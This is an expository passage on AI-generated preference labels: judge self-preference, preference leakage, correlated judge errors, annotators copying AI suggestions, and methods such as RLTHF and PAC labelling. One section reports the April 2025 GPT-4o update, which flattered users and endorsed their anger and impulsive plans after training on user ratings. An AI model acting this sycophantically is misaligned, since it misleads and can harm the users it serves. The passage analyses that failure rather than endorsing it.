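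The cause of a judge's error matters less for training labels than in a debate about self-recognition. A judge that picks a wrong answer because it cannot identify the right one produces the same bad label as a judge that favours its own answers, and switching to another judge of similar ability may not help. The source of the responses matters more, because self-preference can enter the labels directly if a dataset mixes the judge's responses with those of other models. Google's dataset did not mix them.

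A judge may also favour models from its own family. This is hard to measure because a strong family deserves to win more often. Awuni and colleagues tested four families, and the Qwen judge looked heavily biased when they compared its support for Qwen with its support for the others, but Qwen's responses were also the best. They therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same responses. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Averaged over all four families, responses received 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others, and this advantage remained when human verdicts were used to control for quality.

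Familiar wording may be part of the reason. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word-piece in same-family responses, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the measured association. This doesn't show that familiar wording is the cause, since the same features could make a response both easier to predict and better.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. Developers often train a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, then use the stronger model as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured the advantage this gives the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, and had the three large models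 judge the students against each other.

The leakage score compares the win rates two judges give the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess with the corresponding one for Gemini's student. The table shows scores for Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini models as the related pair, averaged over two sets of test questions.

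| How the judge is related to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers that the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative from the judge's family wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers served only as examples in the student's prompt | −2.7% |

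The first kind of leakage was similar for Qwen students, at 27.9%, but GPT-4o and Llama showed almost none when paired with each other. That result is hard to interpret because two judges that share preferences may both overrate both students, and a score based on the difference between the judges would then be close to zero.

Preference labels caused much less leakage than imitation did. GPT-4 was also the evaluator in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues. If the same pattern held there, GPT-4 would have inflated the scores of the models that imitated it more than those of the models trained on its preference labels. Li and colleagues tested the two training methods with only one small model and one pair of judges, so the size of any such distortion is unknown.

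Leakage is hard to notice. Judges did little better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting habits had a similar effect. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change.

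Li and colleagues also tried several fixes on pairs that people had labelled, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student than wrongly rejected one. The gap was 17.8 points at first. Having the judge write out its reasoning lowered it to 15.6, while changing the instructions or paraphrasing the answers raised it slightly. Adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out set lowered it to 7.3. Using an unrelated judge would be simpler, but few developers disclose enough about their training data for an outsider to choose one confidently.

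### Why adding more judges doesn't solve the problem

If judges have different biases, pooling their votes should cancel many of those biases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

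A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one if their errors are perfectly correlated. The measured average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

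The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar tasks the best single judge did better than the panel, and on a set of preference pairs the nine judges gave only as much information as 2.0 independent votes. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

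Some of this shared error may come from ambiguous sentences, since nine models that choose the same defensible reading all count as wrong if most people chose another. Human annotators' errors also overlap, but less, with corresponding figures of 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that simply mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled set doesn't generally correct the bias either. A later section describes how to use a human sample to estimate the bias and subtract it.

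### When users' ratings misled: the GPT-4o update

Human feedback can also be cheap, plentiful and biased. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's tests did not stop it.

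OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings can be useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

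Other changes, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of a user, may also have contributed. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of each change, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the ratings alone. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI went with the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

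The user trial had a weakness similar to preference leakage. OpenAI measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will score better in such a trial, and a larger trial will only increase the statistical confidence in that result. The expert testers were useful because they applied a different standard.

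By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to change how it used feedback, to favour long-term satisfaction. A shortage of ratings had not caused the problem, so these remedies change what the company measures and who can object.

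### Annotators who hand the task to an AI

Labels described as human can also contain AI errors. Many labelling platforms show annotators an AI's suggested answer and ask them to check it. An annotator who accepts every suggestion saves time, and if the AI is usually right, the buyer may not notice. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows mathematically why paying annotators for accuracy becomes a poor way to prevent this as the AI improves.

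In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. An annotator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and catches an AI error with probability q(e). The submitted answer is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). With no effort, this probability is 1 − p, so an annotator who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 99% of the time will appear 99% accurate.

Suppose the buyer pays a reward R for each correct answer. As a simple case, let q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and assume annotators care only about their average payoff. Extra effort raises the expected reward at a rate of R × p and has a marginal cost of e, so the annotator does best by choosing e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.8, the buyer must pay 4 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The effort costs the annotator only 0.32 in either case.

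This is the incentive collapse of the paper's title. Yin and colleagues prove that with simple rewards like these, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for an accurate batch, the payment to annotators who are indifferent to risk must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, so it has no upper limit as p approaches zero. The proof covers ordinary spot checks and payments for agreeing with other annotators, because an annotator who copies a good AI will usually pass the checks and agree with the others.

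Their solution is to plant errors. With probability ρ, the platform shows the annotator a suggestion that the buyer knows is wrong, and pays a bonus b if the annotator corrects it. In the simple case above, the annotator's best level of effort is now ρ × b, whatever the AI's own error rate. If one task in ten contains a planted error and the bonus is 8, effort is again 0.8. The expected bonus is 0.1 × 0.8 × 8 = 0.64 per task, and it does not change as the AI improves.

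The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or annotators will learn to look only for the fakes. A buyer can create them by altering a good suggestion or reusing an AI mistake that someone has already corrected. If annotators are secretly using their own chatbot, the buyer doesn't control the suggestions and must instead find tasks that the chatbot gets wrong. Yin and colleagues note that this is less satisfactory because it may distort the mix of tasks.

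They also combined the scheme with a method for choosing which items to send to annotators, and simulated it on a survey of American voters and a set of protein measurements. The combined method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey, and about 70% less on the proteins, to estimate a quantity with the same precision. Those savings depend on the simulation's simple effort and cost functions, and on annotators who know the rules and respond rationally. The simulation involved no real annotators, so it doesn't show how often people copy an AI or how they would react to planted errors. A buyer could get some idea of how often annotators copy an AI by counting the planted errors they leave uncorrected.

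The scheme suits factual labels better than preference labels. A buyer can plant a wrong date or a false medical claim, but planting a wrong preference is harder because careful people often disagree about which response is better. That disagreement also makes it difficult to pay preference labellers for accuracy. Planted errors would work best on pairs where one response contains a definite mistake and the AI's suggested verdict favours that response.

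## Sending people the labels the AI probably got wrong: the RLTHF experiment

If an AI labels three pairs in four correctly, a person who checks pairs at random spends most of the time confirming good labels. Unlike Google's researchers, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), tried to choose which pairs people would label by finding the bad labels first. The team, mostly at Microsoft, reports that human labels on 6–7% of the pairs did as well as human labels on all of them. But the experiment involved no new human labellers, and the "human" labels came from public datasets that a reward model had already corrected.

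RLTHF is intended for companies that adapt a model to a customer's needs. Often only the customer's specialists may read the data, so the company can't use it to tune the judge's prompt or send it to crowd workers. The specialists' time then limits how many labels the company can get.

### How the reward model finds suspect labels

GPT-4o labels the pairs first. Its prompt describes the task and the customer's criteria, with a few examples if the customer supplies them. Xu and colleagues did not tune the wording. They then trained a reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on GPT-4o's labels and had it score the same pairs it had just learned from. For each pair they calculated

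gap = r(response GPT-4o chose) − r(response GPT-4o rejected)

and sorted the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest. A gap of +2 means that the reward model gives GPT-4o's choice an 88% chance of being the better response, and a gap of −2 only 12%.

The reward model's scores can contradict some of its training labels because it has to score every pair in the same way, and two passes over the data are probably too few for it to memorise exceptions. If GPT-4o chose the more accurate summary in most pairs and the less accurate one in a few, the reward model learns to give accurate summaries higher scores, and the exceptions get negative gaps. If neither response in a pair has a feature that the reward model has learned to reward, the gap is near zero.

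The gaps, plotted from largest to smallest, form a curve with two sharp bends, which Xu and colleagues call the elbow and the knee. GPT-4o's labels were most accurate before the elbow, where the gaps are large, and became less accurate further along the curve, so the method accepts the labels before the elbow. At the far end, it reverses labels without asking anyone. The cut-off for this is the gap at the elbow with its sign changed, because reversing a label changes the sign of the gap. If the elbow is at +2, a pair with a gap below −2 would sit before the elbow once its label was reversed. People label the pairs next to this cut-off.

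This ranking finds labels that conflict with GPT-4o's usual choices, but it is poor at finding errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers markdown, the reward model will learn to do the same. The resulting wrong labels will get large positive gaps, so the method will accept them. The customer does check a sample from the top of the ranking, but this covers less than 0.1% of the pairs, or at most about 160 in the larger of the two datasets. That is enough to show that GPT-4o had misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a moderate bias. The approach in the next section, asking the AI how confident it is in each label, has a similar weakness because the AI can be confidently wrong.

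### Repeating the cycle on a quarter of the data

The next reward model learns from the human-labelled pairs and from AI-labelled pairs higher up the ranking. Each human-labelled pair appears four times in the training data, because a small number of human labels would otherwise have little influence. The method drops doubtful AI-labelled pairs below a cut-off, and a setting called the back-off ratio controls how far above the knee that cut-off lies. The ratio stays at 60% for three rounds, then falls to 40%, 20% and 10%, because cleaner labels make it safer to keep more pairs.

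The new reward model then scores all the pairs again, including the dropped ones, and people label a new batch. Later rounds can reveal errors that the first ranking missed. Suppose people reject several responses that use a lot of markdown but answer the question badly. The next reward model rewards markdown less, so other pairs in which GPT-4o chose the markdown response move down the ranking, and people label some of them.

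Spreading the human labels over four rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points compared with collecting them all at once. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model generalises from the labelled pairs to similar ones. But batches of 4% worked about as well as batches of 8%, and each round requires retraining the reward model and waiting for more human labels. They recommend about two batches.

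They also ran the whole cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the last reward model to label the full dataset. For the same number of human labels, working on a half or a quarter of the pairs gave better results than working on all of them. An eighth seemed to contain too little variety.

### Accuracy, label counts and cost

The experiment used two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, from the OpenAI project by Stiennon and colleagues. Google used the same comparisons.

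With GPT-4o's labels alone, preference accuracy on held-out pairs was 74.7% for HH-RLHF and 78.8% for TL;DR. Targeted human labels raised it to 89.6% and 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then relabelled each full dataset with the last model in the cycle and trained one more reward model on the result, and accuracy reached 91.8% and 89.6%.

Each round used human labels for 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the full dataset, so the reported shares of 6% and 7% correspond to six and seven rounds. The table shows these shares as numbers of labels. Xu and colleagues give no prices, so the table's costs are based on Google's estimate of $0.67 per human label.

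| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the full dataset | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Pairs in the quarter | 40,250 | 23,250 |
| Human labels used | 9,660 | 6,510 |
| Human labels as a share of the quarter | 24% | 28% |
| Approximate share GPT-4o got wrong | 25% | 21% |
| Cost of the human labels | $6,500 | $4,400 |
| Cost of human labels for every pair | $108,000 | $62,000 |

Labelling the quarter of each dataset with GPT-4o would add about $2,400 for HH-RLHF and $1,400 for TL;DR, at Google's estimate of $0.06 a label. The saving in dollars is much larger when specialists do the human labelling. One medical project paid its physicians $4 a pair, and at that rate 9,660 labels would cost about $39,000, compared with $644,000 for all 161,000.

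The figure of 6% makes the human share sound smaller than it was in the part of the data where people worked. In the HH-RLHF quarter, GPT-4o got roughly 10,200 pairs wrong and people labelled 9,660. With a perfect ranking, they could have corrected nearly all of the errors by hand. In the TL;DR quarter, people labelled about 6,500 pairs and GPT-4o got only about 4,900 wrong. (These error counts are estimates, because they assume that GPT-4o was wrong as often on the training pairs as the starting accuracy on held-out pairs implies.)

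Choosing pairs therefore reduced the human work about fourfold, from the whole quarter to roughly a quarter of it. The last reward model provided the other fourfold reduction by labelling the remaining 121,000 HH-RLHF pairs without any human check. Together, these steps account for the reported reduction of about 17-fold for HH-RLHF and 14-fold for TL;DR. The second reduction doesn't depend on targeting, because any reward model can label pairs outside its training data. A developer who paid people to label a random quarter in full could also use a reward model to label the rest.

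### How much of the gain comes from choosing the pairs

For comparison, Xu and colleagues added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs and kept the AI labels on the rest. This barely raised accuracy. With 6% human labels, the gain from RLTHF was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. RLTHF added 15 points on HH-RLHF, so the random labels must have added only about one.

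If the AI is wrong on 25% of pairs, having people check a random 6% of all pairs corrects only 1.5% of the labels, so random checking could hardly have improved them much. Even perfect targeting could correct at most 6% of the labels, so most of the 15-point gain must come from how the reward model used the corrections.

The random version also lacked the other parts of the method. It used each human label once, and AI labels made up the remaining 94% of its data. In RLTHF, human labels made up more than half of the training examples in the last round. The method repeated 9,660 human-labelled pairs four times, which gives 38,640 examples, while the quarter contains only 30,590 other pairs, some of which the method drops. Xu and colleagues themselves call the random baseline a "strawman".

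They also ran the method with parts removed, this time starting from labels by GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The table gives preference accuracy at the start and after five rounds.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0% → 75.7% | 74.7% → 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful pairs | 75.0% → 75.8% | 74.7% → 76.0% |
| Full method | 75.0% → 87.7% | 74.7% → 83.7% |

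The run without human labels shows that a reward model can't improve much by repeatedly cleaning up its own training data. Dropping the labels that conflict with its predictions makes the data more consistent, but adds no information about what people want.

The second row shows how little targeting alone achieved. After five rounds, people had labelled 20% of the quarter, and the ranking had chosen every one of those pairs. Accuracy rose by only about one point, no more than it had with random labels in the earlier test. Xu and colleagues think this is because wrong AI labels left in the data make the ranking less useful and outweigh the corrections.

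Xu and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would help to show how much targeting helps. One would choose pairs at random but still repeat the human labels and drop doubtful AI labels. The other would train a reward model only on 9,660 randomly chosen human labels, which is the simplest option for a team with that budget. Without these comparisons, the large advantage over the random version could come mostly from giving human labels more weight.

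Using each human label only once slowed progress in the early rounds, while using it eight times worsened results in the later ones, probably because the reward model fit those pairs too closely. Xu and colleagues suggest repeating each label more at first and less as human labels accumulate.

The choice of AI labeller mattered less. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR. Once people had labelled 10% of the pairs, the gap on HH-RLHF had shrunk to 0.4 points, and GPT-4o mini was 0.2 points ahead on TL;DR. This could be a reason for a developer to use the cheaper model. The result also fits the calculation above, since the first AI labels can't matter much once human labels dominate the training examples.

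### A reward model had corrected the "human" labels

When the method selected a pair for human labelling, Xu and colleagues looked up its label in the public dataset. This is a common and reasonable way to test a labelling method cheaply, but the simulation wasn't fair because they had first changed many of the labels people gave.

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels both as the simulated annotators' answers and as the reference labels for measuring accuracy. They explain the procedure in an appendix and argue that both datasets contain many mistakes, which would unfairly penalise a method that sends people the difficult pairs, where human labels are more often wrong.

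If a label is changed whenever it differs from the reward model's choice, the reference labels all end up being that model's choices. People's judgements shaped the model, but its output determined the final label for each pair.

This helps to explain accuracies of around 90%. In Google's experiment, a reward model trained on human labels predicted unseen human choices on helpfulness only 76% of the time. A reward model's choices are much easier for another reward model to learn to predict, because they are always the same for the same pair and don't include the careless mistakes that people make.

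Judged against the altered labels, the original annotators were also only about as accurate as GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues reversed 25% of the HH-RLHF labels and 20% of the TL;DR labels, so the original annotators' accuracy against the reference labels is 75% and 80%, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o at the start. The annotators' figures come from training pairs and GPT-4o's from held-out pairs, but they are close enough to suggest that crowd workers like the original annotators would have corrected about as many of GPT-4o's labels as they made wrong, at least on an average pair. The experiment instead used annotators who never contradicted the reference labels.

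Real annotators would find the selected pairs harder than average. In the OpenAI summarisation project, even the researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons. If their mistakes were independent, each researcher was right about 77% of the time. If equally accurate people labelled 1,000 selected pairs, of which GPT-4o had labelled 400 correctly, they would get 770 right. That is a gain of 370, compared with 600 for the simulated annotators. Each of their 230 mistakes would then appear four times in the training data.

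Xu and colleagues reply in part that people with fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, and a developer could spend some of the money saved on more careful labelling. Three people could judge each of the 9,660 HH-RLHF pairs for about $19,400, still far below $108,000. But that would require 28,980 human judgements, equal to 18% of the full dataset, and a majority vote would not help where most annotators share a preference that the customer's specialists would reject.

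Training on the altered labels instead of the original ones raised the model's win rate by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 on TL;DR. The HH-RLHF result is fairly good evidence that the changes removed more errors than they introduced. It isn't conclusive, because an LLM judged the results and consistent labels may be easier to learn from even when they don't match what people want any better.

The accuracy figures therefore support a narrower claim than the headline one. A reward model that starts from GPT-4o's labels can come close to reproducing another reward model's choices after training on 6–7% of them. This helps show how far corrections spread, but it doesn't establish how many labels from real people would have the same effect.

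### Win rates against real human labels

A second test is how well the trained models perform, and here the original human labels can serve as the comparison. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, to imitate good responses, then used DPO to train separate copies on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each copy's responses with those of the model before DPO, on 4,000 unseen prompts per dataset. The table also includes results for the copies trained on the original human labels, which Xu and colleagues report separately in the appendix.

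| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, altered by the reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, unaltered | 51.0% | 59.4% |

With 4,000 prompts, each figure could be about 1.5 points too high or too low by chance. A two-point difference between two rows is on the edge of what chance could produce, even before considering that a second training run might give a slightly different model.

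By this measure, GPT-4o's labels were already about as good as the unaltered human labels. They trailed by 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 on TL;DR, and neither difference is clear. This agrees with Google's finding on the same summarisation data. If "human-level" means matching the labels people actually gave, this test needed almost no human labels. The 6–7% was needed only to match and exceed the altered labels.

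Matching the human labels is a low standard on HH-RLHF. With win rates of 49.2% and 51.0%, neither GPT-4o's labels nor the original human ones made the model noticeably better than it was before DPO. Matching them is therefore little evidence that either set is good enough for a real product.

RLTHF's strongest result is its win rate, which was the highest on both datasets. It beat the unaltered human labels by 7.1 points on HH-RLHF and 2.9 on TL;DR, and the altered ones by 2.4 and 2.1. Starting from GPT-4o mini's labels on TL;DR, it raised the win rate from 56.4% to 62.4%. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the larger gains, so RLTHF did produce more useful labels for DPO, at least in Claude's judgement.

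Xu and colleagues attribute the lead over the full set of human labels to their method filtering out noise and bias. This explains the lead over the unaltered labels well, but it is less convincing for the altered ones, because a reward model had already removed every label it disagreed with. Several rounds of filtering may have worked better than one, or RLTHF may have kept some of GPT-4o's preferences that Claude shares. Shared preferences can't explain everything, since GPT-4o's labels alone scored worst. A lead of about two points could also be due to chance.

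Judging with Claude instead of a GPT model was a sensible precaution against self-preference, and instructing it to favour concise answers should limit length bias. But no people compared the finished responses, and any preference that GPT-4o and Claude share would favour the model trained on GPT-4o's labels. The near-tie between AI and human labels therefore calls for particular caution.

### Applying the 6–7% figure to other projects

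Claru's *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains*, a vendor's page, misreports the result. It cites the experiment as evidence that 600–700 expert labels, with a trained "teacher model", can replace 10,000 crowd labels. The experiment used no experts and didn't compare expert labels with crowd labels, so it can't show how many crowd labels an expert label can replace.

There is also little reason to expect the percentage to hold for a dataset of 10,000 pairs. A quarter of that is 2,500 pairs. In the experiment, even an eighth of the data was about 20,000 pairs for HH-RLHF and 11,600 for TL;DR, and that already seemed to limit accuracy. A developer with 10,000 pairs would probably have to run the cycle on all of them. If people again had to label 24–28% of those pairs, they would need to provide 2,400–2,800 labels instead of 600–700.

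The share would also change with the AI's error rate. A judge wrong on 10% of pairs leaves fewer errors to correct than one wrong on 25%, but its errors may be more consistent and so harder for the ranking to find. A developer can estimate the error rate before buying labels in bulk by having qualified people label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs. Those labels should be kept out of training so that the developer can also use them to check whether the method worked. The pairs selected by the ranking can't be used for this, because their AI labels are unusually likely to be wrong.

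Xu and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Independent replications are hard to find. The most informative replication would recruit new annotators, give them the selected pairs, leave their answers unaltered, and ask other people to compare the finished models. It would also give the same annotators the same number of random pairs and repeat those labels in the same way. If the model trained on the targeted labels still did better, the advantage would have to come from how the pairs were chosen.

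## Buying enough expert labels to keep errors under a set limit

With RLTHF, the user chooses how many human labels to collect and measures the dataset's accuracy afterwards. A hospital or law firm may prefer to decide first how many wrong labels it can tolerate, then find out how many expert labels that requires. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a procedure for this with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds however poor the AI labeller is, but with a poor one the experts end up labelling nearly everything.

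### How a random sample sets the threshold

The buyer chooses two numbers. ε is the largest acceptable share of wrong labels, and α is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For a dataset of n items, the guarantee is

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(Yᵢ, Ỹᵢ) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − α

Yᵢ is the label an expert would give item i, and Ỹᵢ is its label in the finished dataset. ℓ is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. With the error limit and the allowed chance of exceeding it both set at 5%, at most one run in twenty will produce a dataset in which more than 5% of the labels differ from the experts'. The items are fixed, so chance only affects which ones the experts sample.

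Suppose there are 1,000 items, so the limit is 50 wrong labels. The AI labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. Experts then label 200 items chosen at random, and the buyer goes through these from the most confident AI label to the least, counting the AI's mistakes. If the AI's more confident labels contained 50 mistakes, a sample of 200 would include four or fewer of them only about 2.6% of the time, but five or fewer about 6.2%. The buyer can therefore accept four mistakes but not five, and sets the threshold at the uncertainty score of the fifth mistake.

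If this score is 0.2 and 600 of the 1,000 items score lower, experts must label the other 400. They have already labelled about 80 of these in the sample of 200, so they label about 320 more. That brings the total to about 520 expert labels, and the remaining 480 items keep their AI label. The sample contained four mistakes among the confident labels, which suggests about 20 among all 600. The experts have already corrected those four, so the finished dataset probably contains about 16 wrong labels, well below the limit of 50. The buyer pays for this margin because the true number of mistakes could be higher than a sample of 200 suggests.

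Testing many thresholds on the same sample doesn't increase the risk of being misled by chance here, as it normally would, because raising the threshold can only add mistakes. The procedure fails only if the sample contains misleadingly few mistakes at the lowest threshold where the true share of mistakes exceeds ε, and the chance of that is at most α.

The random sample includes labels the AI was confident about, so this procedure can't miss a large number of confident mistakes, as RLTHF's ranking can. If the AI is often wrong when it is confident, the fifth mistake appears early in the sorted sample and more items go to the experts.

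### Savings on three text datasets

Candès and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on each of three datasets that researchers had already labelled, with ε and α set at 5%. GPT-4o labelled the texts and gave its confidence in each label. The table shows the average share of items that needed no expert label and the error rate that 95% of runs did not exceed. For comparison, the last column shows the result of a fixed rule that accepts GPT-4o's label whenever its stated confidence exceeds 90%.

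| Task | GPT-4o's error rate | Wrong labels, PAC labelling | Expert labels saved, PAC labelling | Fixed rule: saved (wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 17.8% (3.0%) |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 62.5% (10.1%) |
| Spotting misinformation | 18.6% | 3.8% | 18.1% | 50.4% (7.1%) |

The fixed rule saved more in every case but exceeded the 5% error limit on two of the three tasks, and a buyer couldn't have known in advance which two.

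The savings from PAC labelling are modest, and a simple calculation suggests that GPT-4o's stated confidence contributed little to them. If the buyer ignored that confidence and kept GPT-4o's labels on a random 13.3% of the items, an error rate of 37.7% would make 5% of the dataset wrong. By the same calculation, the buyer could keep 20% of GPT-4o's labels for the headlines and 27% for misinformation, or a little less with a safety margin. PAC labelling clearly beat these figures only on the headlines, and on misinformation it saved less than random selection would. If GPT-4o's confidence had identified its mistakes perfectly, the savings could have been 67%, 80% and 86% respectively.

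The limit also applies to the dataset as a whole, where most labels came from experts and count as correct by definition, so the error rate among the AI labels alone is much higher than 5%. On the news articles, wrong labels amounting to 4.1% of the dataset would be between a fifth and a third of the labels GPT-4o supplied. A buyer who cares about the AI-labelled items in particular needs a different guarantee. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), a project on labelling cell types, describes Conformal Labeling, which limits the share of errors among the selected AI labels.

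### A slower model between the AI and the expert

Some items that are too hard for a fast, cheap model may still not need a person. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle tier, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers. The fast model labels items below a lower threshold, the reasoning model labels those between that and an upper threshold, and people label the rest. The method uses a sample with known answers to calculate an upper estimate of the error for each pair of thresholds, then picks the pair with the lowest labelling cost whose estimate stays within the limit.

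The experiments used two small Qwen3 models and a 5% error limit. Savings are relative to having people label everything, and the last column shows the better of the two results from combining people with only one model.

| Benchmark | Errors, fast model alone | Errors, reasoning model alone | Errors, HyPAC | Saving, HyPAC | Saving, one model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 20.2% | 18.4% | 4.1% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
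| MATH-500 | 8.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| MATH-L5 (harder mathematics) | 8.9% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 72.6% | 63.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 20.9% | 11.0% | 4.5% | 46.1% | 45.4% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 7.3% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 86.5% | 75.3% |

The middle tier helped most where the reasoning model could almost do the job alone. The model's error rate on MATH-500 and HumanEval+ was already below 5%, so a buyer who knew this would have needed no human labels. But confirming it takes a large sample. With the 300 problems set aside for MATH-500, a measured error rate of 4% is consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%.

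The 78.5% saving doesn't count the labels used to set the thresholds. For MATH-500, Zeng and colleagues set the thresholds using known answers to about 270 of 300 problems, then measured the saving on the other 200. Counting those 270 answers as human labels lowers the saving across all 500 problems to about 36%. On a dataset of 100,000 items, labelling the same number would barely reduce the saving.

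The prices are also artificial. No people took part. Zeng and colleagues used the benchmark's answers in place of human labels and priced each one at 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), the longest answer they allowed a model to give. A physician's label costs far more than that, so in medicine the total cost would depend almost entirely on how many items people label.

### Whether an AI's confidence finds its errors

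These savings depend on how well the uncertainty score separates right labels from wrong ones. When Candès and colleagues applied the fixed rule, GPT-4o was wrong on 14% to 17% of the items where its stated confidence was above 90%, depending on the task. A well-calibrated labeller, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, would have been wrong on fewer than 10%.

Candès and colleagues grouped the news articles by the political leaning of their source and used a small expert-labelled sample to adjust GPT-4o's confidence within each group. This raised the share of expert labels saved from 13.7% to 16.7%. They saved more by training a small model to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to produce a new uncertainty score. GPT-4o alone saved 13.8% of the expert labels and Claude alone saved 8.4%, while combining them through the small model saved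 41.6%. Training the small model also requires expert-labelled articles.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words are often a better guide than the confidence it states. When Zeng and colleagues combined the fast Qwen model with people, using word probabilities saved 43.8% on the logic puzzles, while using stated confidence saved 1.1%. On MMLU-Redux, the savings were 49.0% and 37.6%. Stated confidence did slightly better on the harder mathematics. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, researchers can still use stated confidence, or run the model several times and measure how often its answers differ.

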